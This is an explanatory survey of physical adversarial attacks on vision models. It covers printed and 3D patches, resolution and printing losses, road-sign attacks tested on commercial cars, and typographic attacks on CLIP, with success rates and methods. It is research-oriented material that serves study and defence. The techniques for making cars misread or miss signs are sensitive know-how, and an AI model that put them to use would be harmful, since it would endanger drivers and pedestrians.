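Like most computed attacks, three-dimensional attacks were developed for classifiers before detectors. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compares four earlier 3D attacks on classifiers, starting with Athalye's turtle, with three attacks on vehicle detectors from 2022 and 2023. None of the detector attacks aims for a chosen label, but the paper's own attack, TT3D, does. It is meant to work on classifiers that the attacker can't inspect.

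TT3D starts from a few photographs of an object and trains a small network that gives the colour of every point on the object's surface. Earlier methods changed those colours directly, one point at a time. TT3D changes the network's settings instead, so neighbouring points tend to change together, and it also moves the surface slightly. The main digital test targeted ResNet-101. Changing colours directly succeeded on 99.9% of views against ResNet-101, but on no more than 8.7% against any of ten other classifiers. TT3D succeeded on 89.0% against ResNet-101 and on between 51.5% and 89.1% against the others.

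The researchers then printed 20 objects, ten for each of two classifiers. They placed each object on three backgrounds and circled it with a phone, taking 200 frames per circuit. The classifiers gave the chosen label in 76.5% to 91.6% of frames, depending on the model and background. These rates are similar to or better than those for Athalye's turtle and baseball, and they come from ten times as many objects.

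Huang and colleagues also tested TT3D, though only in simulation, on a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt names. Shown rendered objects, the detector found the target label with a confidence above 0.5 in 76.94% of cases. Each object appeared alone on a plain white background, which makes detection much more like classification. The paper doesn't report how often the detector found the same label on unaltered objects.

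Patch size is harder to choose when a classifier has to handle objects of many shapes, because a patch that fits a bus would cover a bottle completely. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), which tests a classifier on simulated 3D objects, sets the patch to 20% of each object's bounding box and places it at the centre. A detector would predict the same kind of box, but here the box only scales the patch. The program draws the patch on the object's surface, so it bends with the object and looks consistent from every side.

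### Thermal and aerial images

The surveys list no thermal attacks transferred from detectors to classifiers, although thermal attacks seem to have begun with detectors and would be a natural place to look for such a transfer. A thermal classifier that chooses between "person" and "no person" might be an easy target for the existing methods, because insulation that hides a person from a detector would also make the "no person" label more likely. To fool a classifier that names the kind of vehicle in view, the same insulation would have to make one kind of vehicle look like another.

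The evidence for aerial images is also one-sided. Mei and colleagues tested detectors with several patches on or beside the targets, but tested classifiers only with digital perturbations. Aerial classifiers usually assign one label, such as "airport", to a whole scene. A patch on one aircraft may hide it from a detector, but the runways, the terminal and the other aircraft still show that the scene is an airport. An attacker would probably have to cover much more ground or use a patch as conspicuous as Brown's toaster.

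## What is lost between the computed pattern and the camera image

An attacker computes a pattern as a grid of exact colours, but the model receives a photograph of it. In between, the printer changes the colours, the surface and viewing angle distort the shape, and the lens and sensor blend fine details together. The camera's software usually compresses the photograph, and another program resizes it for the model. These losses are the same for classifiers and detectors until the last step, when a classifier often gets a close crop and a detector gets the whole frame. The same loss can still affect one model more than another, because models rely on different features.

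*Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (Jan, Messou and colleagues, 2019) measured the combined loss from printing and photographing in attacks on a classifier. The group computed perturbations of up to 30 brightness levels for 102 images, each meant to make Inception v3 choose its least likely label, then printed the images and photographed them from straight ahead with a phone. They measured how often the attacker's chosen label survived, unlike Kurakin's destruction rate, which is based on how often the correct label came back.

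| Method | Chosen label, digital | Chosen label, photographed | Correct label, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 100% | 0% | 69% |
| RP2 (without a sticker mask) | 100% | 55% | 17% |
| EOT | 100% | 78% | 3% |
| D2P | 100% | 91% | 0% |

All four methods worked perfectly on the digital files, so a digital test could not have ranked them. Even with the limit raised to 70 brightness levels, the basic iterative method had a success rate of only 1% on camera images.

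Jan and colleagues' own method, D2P ("digital to physical"), uses an image generator to predict how a picture would look after printing and photographing. They trained the generator on 200 other images, each paired with a photograph of its print. The attack passes the original picture through the generator and uses EOT to add a perturbation to the result. They reasoned that a picture loses most of its detail on the first trip through a printer and camera, so a perturbation built on an already degraded picture should survive the next trip better. Their evidence is mixed. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, pictures fell to 0.69 after one trip, 0.54 after two and 0.49 after three, but the mean squared error grew by roughly similar amounts on each of the first three trips. The comparison also favours D2P somewhat, because its 30-level limit applies to the degraded picture, which already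 differs from the original.

Changing the equipment mattered less than changing the model. D2P still succeeded on 90% of images with a different phone and 97% with a sharper laser printer. The laser printer also raised EOT's success rate to 91%, the same as D2P's on the first printer. On three other classifiers, D2P's success rate fell to between 35% and 54%.

### Colours a printer can reproduce

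The non-printability score keeps a pattern close to a list of printable colours, but many researchers use a generic list instead of measuring their own printer. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) used a printed and photographed chart of 512 colours to train a small network to predict how each colour would look in a photograph. The mean squared error between the file of one adversarial sticker and its photograph was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of about 30 brightness levels out of 255. The network's prediction was closer to the photograph than the file was.

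Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how much a printer's limits affect an attack. They printed a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours, scanned it, and aligned the scan with the file using corner markers. The median difference between requested and printed colours was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. The printed colours were also duller, with an average colour intensity 46% lower.

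They then computed two decals for vehicle roofs, each 2 metres square, with identical settings except for the colours allowed. One decal could use the evenly spaced colours, and the other could use only colours from the printed chart. They tested both in simulated aerial pictures, mostly on segmentation models, which label every pixel, and also on four detectors, but not on any image classifiers. The table shows how often each model failed to find a vehicle that it had found without a decal, averaged over three versions of each computed decal.

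| Model | Evenly spaced colours | Printer's colours | Ordinary decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 (segmentation) | 65.5% | 77.5% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation) | 10.6% | 14.7% | 0.1% |
| CLIPSeg (segmentation from a text prompt) | 55.3% | 43.4% | 32.6% |
| FCOS (detection) | 6.6% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| YOLOv8n (detection) | 6.2% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Limiting the colours lowered the attack's success rate by 12 percentage points on CLIPSeg and by one or two on these detectors, but raised it on DeepLabv3 and SegFormer-B0. A more vivid set with the same number of colours worked equally well, which ruled out Shrestha and colleagues' suspicion that duller colours might push the search towards patterns that survive the camera better. Three random sets matched for number, lightness and intensity gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%, so the particular hues matter, but nobody has explained why.

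This comparison measures the effect of choosing from fewer colours, not the effect of a printer altering the colours of an unrestricted pattern, which could be larger. In a separate test on SegFormer-B0 with a smaller decal, Shrestha and colleagues restricted the colours, removed fine detail, smoothed the pattern and kept it close to an ordinary design. Together, these constraints cut success from 4.2% to 0.1%.

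### Where the pattern sits

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared three patch designs meant to hide a car from an overhead YOLOv3 detector. The first was a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, the second was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long, and the third was only the two side strips. The physical images were taken from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres above a street, and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. The table shows how much each design reduced the detector's confidence that an object was present in the digital and physical tests of the street scene.

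| Position | Digital | Random pattern, digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.6% | 29.1% | 66% to 80% |
| Three strips around the car | 85.5% | 20.7% | 25% and 57% |
| Two strips beside the car | 67.4% | 15.7% | – |

The roof patch lost little or nothing between digital and physical tests, while the three strips lost between a third and two-thirds of their effect. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on an exact position relative to the car, so small placement errors and changes of viewpoint weaken their effect. The roof patch, by contrast, moves with the car. From the drone, it reduced confidence by 25%, 49% and 79% on three cars, so its effect varied greatly even in the same position.

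The digital and physical columns are only roughly comparable, because the digital figure averages the reduction for each car, while the physical one compares the average confidence in frames with and without the patch. Woo and Lee credit the physical results to Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), whose *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* reports the same figures, so the two papers provide one set of physical evidence. Du's group did not print a random pattern as a control. Since a random roof pattern reduced confidence by 29% digitally, part of the physical effect may come simply from covering the roof.

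Strips on the ground would work poorly against a classifier that receives a close crop, because the crop would remove most of them. A patch on the object itself suits both classification and detection.

### Light and weather

Du's group varied brightness and contrast at random while computing their patches. In the street test, sun and shade made little difference to the printed roof patch. It reduced the detector's confidence by about 75% in both on a grey car, and by 72% and 80% on a white one. For classifiers, the clearest measurements are of projected light, which lost much of its effect as a lecture hall became brighter.

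Both aerial studies also added artificial snow, rain and fog while computing some patches. In Woo and Lee's tests, the patches computed with simulated weather lowered mAP further in all six comparisons. The roof patch, for example, reduced it from 56.2% to 4.1%, compared with 6.0% without simulated weather. Woo and Lee nevertheless conclude that simulated weather doesn't help, because those patches reduced the detector's confidence less. It seems to help reduce correct detections but not average confidence. Du and colleagues printed only patches computed without it, so whether it helps outdoors remains unknown.

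### Detail too fine for the pixels

Suppose a sign 75 cm wide fills 32 pixels of a photograph. Each pixel then covers about 2.3 cm of the sign and records a single colour, roughly the average of everything in that square. Shrestha and colleagues express the limit as

ρ = R · g ÷ s

where R is the number of cells across the pattern, s its width, g the width that one pixel covers, and ρ the number of cells that fall across one pixel. A pattern with 256 cells across the sign has ρ = 256 × 2.34 ÷ 75, or 8, so each pixel averages 8 × 8 = 64 cells. If the cells vary independently by about 80 brightness levels, their averages vary by only 80 ÷ √64 = 10. A sticker 10 cm wide covers more than four pixels and keeps most of its contrast.

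The sign's width in pixels depends on its distance from the camera, and the model's input also depends on the task. For example, a camera like the virtual one in Shrestha's study records pictures 1,280 pixels wide over an angle of 84 degrees. A classifier might get a close crop resized to 32 by 32 pixels, while a detector might get the whole picture shrunk to 416 pixels wide.

| Distance | Sign in the photograph | One classifier pixel covers | One detector pixel covers |
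|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 107 pixels | 2.3 cm | 2.2 cm |
| 16.7 m | 32 pixels | 2.3 cm | 7.2 cm |
| 33.3 m | 16 pixels | 4.7 cm (before enlargement) | 14.4 cm |

At close range, the classifier and the detector lose about the same amount of detail. Further away, the detector loses about three times as much, because shrinking the whole picture to fit its input also shrinks the sign. Cropping preserves fine patterns at these distances, which adds to the earlier objection that it made the RP2 tests too easy. A detector with a larger input would lose less detail.

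Smooth patterns have an advantage even before anyone prints them. In a digital test on a detector with 256-by-256-pixel input, Woo and Lee's strips reduced the detector's confidence by 33% without a smoothness penalty and by 81% with a moderate one. A very strong penalty made the strips almost uniform in colour, and they then reduced confidence by 47%.

In the simulated aerial pictures taken from almost straight above, SegFormer-B0 missed 69.1% of the vehicles with computed decals when the camera was 19 to 30 metres up, but only 3.6% when it was 50 to 63 metres up. An ordinary decal had almost no effect at any height, so the computed pattern itself must have stopped working at the greater heights. This is a segmentation result, but Yuan and Zhang's photographs showed a similar decline with distance for a classifier.

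Shrestha and colleagues also tried printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, photographed from short distances so that each vehicle filled about as many pixels as a real one seen from the air. They took 24 pairs of pictures, with and without the decal, of which 21 matched the simulated heights. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 pictures with a decal. If an attack fails in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is

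1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 13.3% for 21 trials. The simulated rate was 12.1%, so the test could not show whether printing had weakened the attack. Even 13.3% is probably too strict a limit, since the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions and pictures from one position tend to give the same result. Counting each position as one trial raises the limit to 35%. The only success came from closer than the simulated range, as the resolution limit would predict, but one picture is weak evidence.

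### One patch seen from many positions

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang try to measure where a patch works without photographing it from every position. Their method has four steps:

1. Photograph a real scene from many positions and reconstruct it in three dimensions as a large set of soft coloured blobs.
2. Compute a patch for one chosen view with an ordinary attack.
3. Add the patch to the reconstruction by recolouring blobs on the object's surface and adding new ones, which must stay close to that surface.
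4. Render the scene from new positions and run the model on each picture.

They checked the renderings against their photographs of seven objects by running a classifier on both. The attack succeeded in 45.96% of renderings and 45.26% of photographs, but these totals agree partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled. Across the eight combinations of distance and angle, the success rate in renderings differed from that in photographs by an average of 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for a flat patch pasted into the picture. The renderings were least accurate beyond 3 metres, where the attack succeeded on nearly head-on views in 42% of renderings but 25% of photographs. The method handles angle well but seems to underestimate how much a camera loses with distance.

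Yuan and Zhang rendered 2,457 views of each of 87 scenes, 59 centred on a single object and 28 recorded by cars. On three classifiers, patches aimed at a chosen label worked mainly near the view for which they were computed. Untargeted patches and patches that hid objects from two detectors worked over a wider range of views. The attacker's goal may explain this difference better than the type of model. Tilting the camera sideways had little effect because it leaves the patch's size and shape unchanged. In the driving scenes, success rates dropped by different amounts on the two sides of the original view because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only.

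They also tested which parts of EOT matter, using targeted attacks on classifiers. Patches computed without EOT almost never worked from other positions. Training with random changes of angle, position and size restored most of the range. Training only with blur, noise and JPEG compression left success near zero, as did training only with reduced resolution and rounded colour values. Blur and compression mattered more in Kurakin's experiments, where they reversed most of the iterative attacks, because those perturbations were faint. A patch has strong contrasts that compression mostly preserves, so it mainly has to survive changes of viewpoint.

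Changing the weight of the non-printability score made almost no difference. The pictures were rendered without a printer, so this result shows that the score does little harm but doesn't test whether it helps with printed patterns.

*ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for classifiers, leaves out even more of these losses. It provides ten ready-made patches and pastes them into 5,000 stored photographs, with random shifts and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. Among the 127 classifiers tested, those trained to resist adversarial examples still lost some accuracy but almost never gave the attacker's chosen label. Each patch is 50 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide picture and keeps its exact colours, so the benchmark compares models well but cannot show how a patch would perform when printed or seen from further away.

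### Computing the pattern through real equipment

An attacker can also search for a pattern with the real equipment instead of simulating it. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) presents PAPLA, a method that projects a pattern onto an object, photographs the scene, uses the photograph to update the pattern, and repeats. Every trial therefore includes the actual surface, light, lens and sensor noise. In photographs of an unchanging scene taken 30 seconds apart, noise changed 78% of pixels, and the most changed pixel differed by 75 brightness levels on average.

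Biton and colleagues first showed that ordinary patches can lose much of their effect when printed. Two detectors found five unaltered objects with an average confidence of 0.97. Digital patches reduced this to 0.66, but the same patches, professionally printed, reduced it only to 0.90. The table shows YOLOv3's confidence in each object with printed stickers and with PAPLA. With two lenses, the higher of the two scores counts.

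| Object | Sticker, one lens | PAPLA, one lens | PAPLA, two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Model car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

PAPLA did far better than the stickers, but its pattern was both learned physically instead of computed digitally and made of light instead of ink, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. The projector also lit the area around the patch and altered the picture much more than a sticker did. Projecting the digitally computed patch would have separated the benefit of physical learning from the effect of the light. The weaker results with two lenses suggest that a pattern learned from one position may not work well even from a slightly different one.

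PAPLA's effect depended strongly on the surface. It removed all of the detector's confidence on white, light grey and yellow cups, but only 45% on a blue cup. On a model car, the median reduction grew from 0.65% at half a metre to 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres the detector missed the car even without a pattern, so the car was probably already hard to detect at 1.5 metres and a small disturbance was enough. The increase with distance is therefore consistent with the resolution limit.

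Biton and colleagues tested only detectors, but Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, used a similar approach on a classifier, with a printer in place of the projector. A printer and camera provide no gradient, so the attack cannot calculate how a change in the file will affect the photograph. Xu and colleagues write the photograph as

d(x + δ) = x + δ + C

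where x is the original image, δ the perturbation, and C the difference between the photograph and the file. They measure C by printing and photographing the image, then treat it as a constant while computing the gradient. If a pixel has brightness 100 in the file and 120 in the photograph, C is 20, and the attack assumes that raising the file to 101 will raise the photograph to 121. The exact amount may be wrong, but the direction is usually right, and the attack uses only the direction. After each small step, they print and photograph the new version.

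Xu and colleagues tested six images on ResNet-50, which recognised five of them when printed without a perturbation. After an ordinary iterative attack with a limit of 4 brightness levels, the network still labelled three of the printed images correctly. When the attack used the printer and camera during optimisation, with the same limit, the network labelled none of the printed images correctly, although it still labelled three of the digital files correctly. Xu and colleagues identify printing as the main obstacle in their experiment, and their result suggests that even a very faint perturbation can survive it. However, they optimised and tested with the same printer and camera, and any misalignment between photograph and file weakens the method. A moving camera would add the changes of size and angle that their cropping step removed.

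## Tests on working road-sign recognition systems

A road-sign recognition system in a production car has to find the sign in the camera image, decide which sign it is, and combine the results from many frames into one answer. Many systems also keep a sign in memory after recognising it. Most published success rates for attacks count single frames or photographs, so they don't directly show how often a car would get a sign wrong.

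Some systems find and label signs with a single detector such as YOLO, while others crop each sign automatically and pass it to a separate classifier.

### From many frames to one answer

Suppose an attack fools the model in a share p of frames, and the system takes a majority vote over n frames, where n is odd. If the frames are independent, the attack wins the vote with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

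C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of n. With p = 0.6 and five frames, the chances of the attack succeeding on exactly three, four and five frames are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683.

| Success per frame | Vote over 5 frames | Vote over 15 frames | Vote over 25 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 21.3% | 15.4% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

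Voting therefore exaggerates whatever happens in most frames.

Frames from a moving car are not independent, however. At 30 frames per second and 60 kilometres per hour, the car moves only about half a metre between frames, so consecutive frames are nearly identical and the model tends to make the same mistake in all of them. Suppose a car's camera records a sign in 15 frames, and the attack always fails in the first six, when the sign is far away, and always works in the last nine. The attack succeeds in 60% of frames, but a vote over all 15 gives the wrong sign on every drive, not on 78.7% of drives as the formula predicts. A vote over the first five frames gives the correct sign on every drive.

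Even without an attacker, a system that requires consistent readings across frames will miss some signs. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a speed-limit reader that combines frames in a tracking window. In about 35 minutes of driving past 39 signs, it had a precision of 95.45% and a recall of 53.85%, which corresponds to 21 signs read correctly and one false alarm. Its predictions were unstable in rain at night and in heavy fog.

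### Two early road tests

*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) replaced the hand-made crops of the RP2 tests with an automatic pipeline. The pipeline detected circles in the video frame, cropped each one and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels. A classifier trained on German road signs then labelled each crop, and the pipeline discarded low-confidence labels.

Besides altering real traffic signs, the researchers altered company logos and blank round signs so that the classifier would label them as traffic signs. The classifier gives every round object some traffic-sign label. This normally does little harm because the confidence is usually low and the label changes from frame to frame, so a system can ignore such objects. The altered logos and blank signs were designed to get the same label with high confidence in many views, so a system could not use low confidence or changing labels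 to rule them out.

The researchers printed two signs of each kind and drove towards them at about 16 kilometres per hour, starting 25 metres away. The pipeline processed one frame in five, about 34 per approach. The table shows how often it gave the attacker's chosen label. The researchers did not use the second classifier to compute the signs.

| Sign | Classifier attacked (average of two signs) | Second classifier (best sign only) |
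|---|---|---|
| Altered traffic sign | 92.8% | 96.7% |
| Altered logo | 52.5% | 32.7% |
| Pattern on a blank sign | 96.5% | 97.7% |

These rates are high partly because of how Sitawarin and colleagues chose the signs and counted the frames. They printed only signs that had done well in simulation, where the average success rate for all 440 altered traffic signs was 36.65%. They also left out frames in which the pipeline found no sign. If it found the sign in 20 of 34 frames and misread it in 18, the reported rate would be 90%, although the attack worked in only 53% of all frames. The test shows that an attack on a classifier can survive automatic cropping, but the researchers built the pipeline themselves, and it did not combine frames.

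A year later, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tested a production car. They worked at Harman, a car electronics company, and had no access to the car's model. They used EOT to compute altered speed-limit signs against their own classifier and hoped that some would transfer to the car's model, though at first they expected fewer than 5% to do so.

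Since printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, the researchers first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from various positions and ran a different classifier on the photographs. Each candidate's score was the share of views in which the classifier misread the altered sign, counting only views in which it read the original correctly. For example, a candidate misread in 24 of 25 such views scored 0.96. About 100 candidates scored above 0.9, and the researchers picked the final set from these by hand.

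They placed the printed signs around a test track in the Negev desert, together with unaltered ones, and drove several laps at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour. The car's internal network gave them only the system's final answer. The system responded to altered signs in four ways:

- it read the original speed limit
- it read the attacker's chosen speed limit
- it did not respond
- it froze for about a minute

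Morgulis and colleagues counted the second and fourth outcomes as successes. About 40% of the printed signs succeeded by this measure, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The 40% applies only to signs that had already passed a demanding selection. It also combines two very different failures, reading a false speed limit and freezing. The researchers counted a missed sign as a failed attack, although a test of hiding would count it as a success.

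The consistency from lap to lap is further evidence against treating frames as independent trials. If the results of each lap were random and independent of the other laps, many signs would have worked on some laps and failed on others.

### Commercial cars that remember signs

Neither test shows how the better-known academic attacks would perform on ordinary cars. Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, made the first large-scale measurement of this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They tried published attacks on four car models, in 30 combinations. Some were meant to hide a real sign and others to make the car report one that wasn't there.

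Repeated runs of the same combination always gave the same result, and some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car. But success against one system was a poor predictor of success against others. The overall success rate was much lower than the academic results had suggested, and no attack on speed-limit signs succeeded.

Ningfei Wang's group traced part of the gap to a feature they call spatial memorisation, which they found to be common in commercial systems. Once a system with this feature recognises a sign, it keeps the result as the car moves along the road, even if the sign is no longer visible to the camera. A system that only votes over recent frames would soon drop a sign it no longer detected.

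Memory affects the two kinds of attack in opposite ways. To hide a sign, the attacker must prevent recognition throughout the approach, because a single lapse is enough for the system to store the sign. To create a false sign, the attacker needs only one moment of success. In the simplest case, where one frame is enough and frames are independent, the probabilities over n frames are

hiding = pⁿ
creating = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

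Per-frame success rates can rank attacks in the wrong order. Over ten frames, a hiding attack that works in 90% of frames succeeds on 35% of approaches, while a false sign that works in 10% of frames succeeds on 65%.

The calculated success rates depend on how much evidence the system requires before it stores a sign. If it requires two detections in a row, the hiding attack succeeds on 92% of approaches and the false sign on only 8%. However, real frames are correlated, so detections usually come in runs. An attack that fails at a particular distance will probably fail for several frames there, which gives the system time to confirm the sign.

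Ningfei Wang's group built success measures that account for memory and rescored existing attacks with them. Some of the results contradict claims in the earlier papers. Accounting for memory can matter even for a very strong attack. In one of the 2018 drive-by videos by Chen's group, Faster R-CNN recognised the altered stop sign in only one of 405 frames, but a car that stored a sign after a single detection would still have recognised it.

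Memory also complicates testing because a car may still have a sign stored that it detected on an earlier run. A later study therefore followed the group's advice to drive away from the site and clear the memory between runs.

### Stronger results in 2025

That later study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Ningfei Wang and colleagues, 2025), presents DiffSign, which creates false signs, the kind of attack that memory helps. DiffSign uses a text-guided image generator to make a picture that people would take for a logo or street art but that a detector detects as a traffic sign.

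In outdoor tests with an ordinary detector, the false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. The false speed-limit sign worked in at least 96.6% of frames in all three conditions. Ma and colleagues argue that, because of spatial memorisation, even the night-time stop sign would succeed every time against the whole system. They inferred this from the frame results, and they tested commercial cars on a sunny afternoon rather than at night.

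Those tests used cars from two leading brands. One could not recognise stop signs, so the researchers used a false 5 km/h limit and a false "Children Crossing" sign. They drove past each arrangement ten times while someone in the back seat watched the displays. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs, which would fit one failure in about 30 runs. The researchers don't report a control with an ordinary picture of the same size, but a car is unlikely to display a 5 km/h limit repeatedly by chance.

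This is a large improvement over the 2024 results in attacks on systems that the attacker cannot inspect. In a digital comparison, an older attack that adjusts individual pixels worked in 98.6% of cases on YOLOv3, the detector it was computed for, but in no more than 20.4% on any of seven others. DiffSign, computed on YOLOv5, worked in 42% to 100% of cases on the other seven.

An attack can fool the model and still have no effect on the car's movement. In a driving simulator, Ma and colleagues found that DiffSign made the car stop in all ten trials, while the older attacks never did. They attribute this mainly to distance. In their outdoor test, YOLOv3 recognised the older pixel-based sign only from about 15 metres, but recognised DiffSign from as far as 30. If the system recognises a false sign too late, the car has no time to react, however reliably the attack works at close range. In *Dynamic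 Deception* (2026), a study of patches carried by pedestrians, several attacks produced many stop-sign detections without making the vehicle stop. The researchers leave the reason for future work.

A second attack from 2025 works at night on real signs. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, used retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source and so looks bright only in a vehicle's headlights. They report success rates of at least 60% on commercial systems. Their project page, *tsr retroreflectivec attack*, gives 60% for a 2024 Toyota Yaris and 75% for a 2024 Nissan E-Note, and contrasts these results with earlier attacks on speed-limit signs, which failed. Those attacks therefore failed partly because of their own limits, as well as because the commercial systems were strong. The new attack is still less dependable than some older ones,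 which had a 100% success rate against particular functions.

### The case for simply knocking the sign over

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) question whether anyone would bother with such attacks. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped to start the field. The group mainly criticises research on defences that assume an attacker can make only tiny changes to an image. Their leading example is the stop sign, because so many papers use it to motivate their work.

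Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down, none of which requires knowledge of machine learning. Knocking the sign down also works against every model, in any light and from any angle, whereas computed stickers take expertise and may not transfer to the car's model. The RP2 stickers are also visible, and Gilmer and colleagues call them "far from subtle".

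They also argue that a safe car must cope with missing and false signs whether or not anyone attacks it. Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and people wear shirts with road signs printed on them. No recogniser is perfect even on ordinary signs. They add that a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but reads ordinary signs less accurately is not obviously an improvement.

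For attacks that hide a sign, the later tests on commercial cars strengthen the first part of the argument. Many computed attacks failed on those cars, and a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach because the system keeps a sign in memory once it is recognised. Removing the sign before the car arrives avoids both problems, because there is no sign for the system to recognise.

One reply is that sabotage affects everyone and soon attracts attention. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes an attack that ultraviolet light switches on, so that it affects only a chosen vehicle or a chosen period. Other drivers see a normal sign before and afterwards. The retroreflective attack is also selective, though less so, because it is inactive by day. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer, but they dispute that an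 attacker strictly needs a change nobody can see.

Another reply is that an attacker can't create a sign by knocking one down. Ma and colleagues stress that their attack leaves real signs alone, so it doesn't depend on where those signs are. An attacker could put up an ordinary fake sign instead, but human drivers would see it too and might report it. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. The picture was less convincing as ordinary scenery, since only 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life.

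These replies give reasons to prefer a computed attack, but they don't answer the argument that a car must handle sign errors anyway. Sitawarin and colleagues had already noted that other sensors, such as radar and satellite positioning, might reveal that a sign doesn't fit the situation. A car that checked a 5 km/h limit against the type of road could reject it whether it came from a computed pattern, a printed shirt or a misreading. The tests on commercial cars did not examine this kind of check. Morgulis's group recorded the recognition system's output and Ma's group watched the displays, so their results show that the cars misread signs but not whether they would have braked.

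## Physical attacks on image-text models used as classifiers

Road-sign classifiers such as LISA-CNN assign labels from a list fixed before training, while an image-text model can use any list its user types in. The best-known image-text model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI published in 2021. Training on captioned pictures also gave CLIP some ability to read, so an attacker can sometimes change its classification by writing a word on a piece of paper and putting it beside the object.

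### Classifying by comparing captions

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. As Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, describe it, OpenAI trained both on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, so that an image and its own caption got similar vectors and mismatched pairs got dissimilar ones. The measure of similarity is the cosine

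similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96.

To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each candidate label, and CLIP picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's. To get probabilities, the program multiplies the similarities by a constant and applies softmax. The table shows an example for a photograph of an apple with and without a note that reads "iPod", using invented similarities and a constant of 100.

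| Caption | Similarity, no note | Probability, no note | Similarity, with note | Probability, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of an apple" | 0.27 | 95.2% | 0.25 | 4.7% |
| "a photo of a pear" | 0.24 | 4.7% | 0.22 | 0.2% |
| "a photo of an iPod" | 0.19 | under 0.1% | 0.28 | 95.0% |

The similarity scores are close, so a small shift in the image's vector can change the predicted label. The attack also depends on which captions the user lists. Without an iPod caption, CLIP would still have answered "apple" in this example, so an attacker who wants a particular wrong label has to guess which labels are on the list.

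### Why a written word changes the label

In March 2021 OpenAI's researchers taped a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, it was more confident in this answer than in the correct one it had given before. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read and with suggesting what the group called typographic attacks. The group also made digital versions. CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2% for a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times, and The Decoder reports that it classified a poodle as a piggy bank when dollar signs covered the picture.

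CLIP probably learned to recognize written words because this helped it match pictures with captions. A caption for a photograph of a shop front or book cover often repeats words visible in the picture. CLIP's training did not teach it to ignore a word that contradicts the object.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced where this happens inside the model. They studied versions of CLIP that divide an image into square tiles and keep one vector for each tile, plus a summary vector for the whole image. Components called attention heads copy information from the tiles into the summary, which CLIP then compares with the captions. At each layer, Hufe and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the written word from the summary vector alone. Accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and was over 99% at the end, whereas information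 about the object built up gradually. A few heads give unusually high weight to tiles with text, and when the researchers reduced how much these heads copied from the tiles, the written words lost much of their effect. This shows that the heads help cause the errors rather than merely respond to text.

### SCAM, a test with handwritten notes

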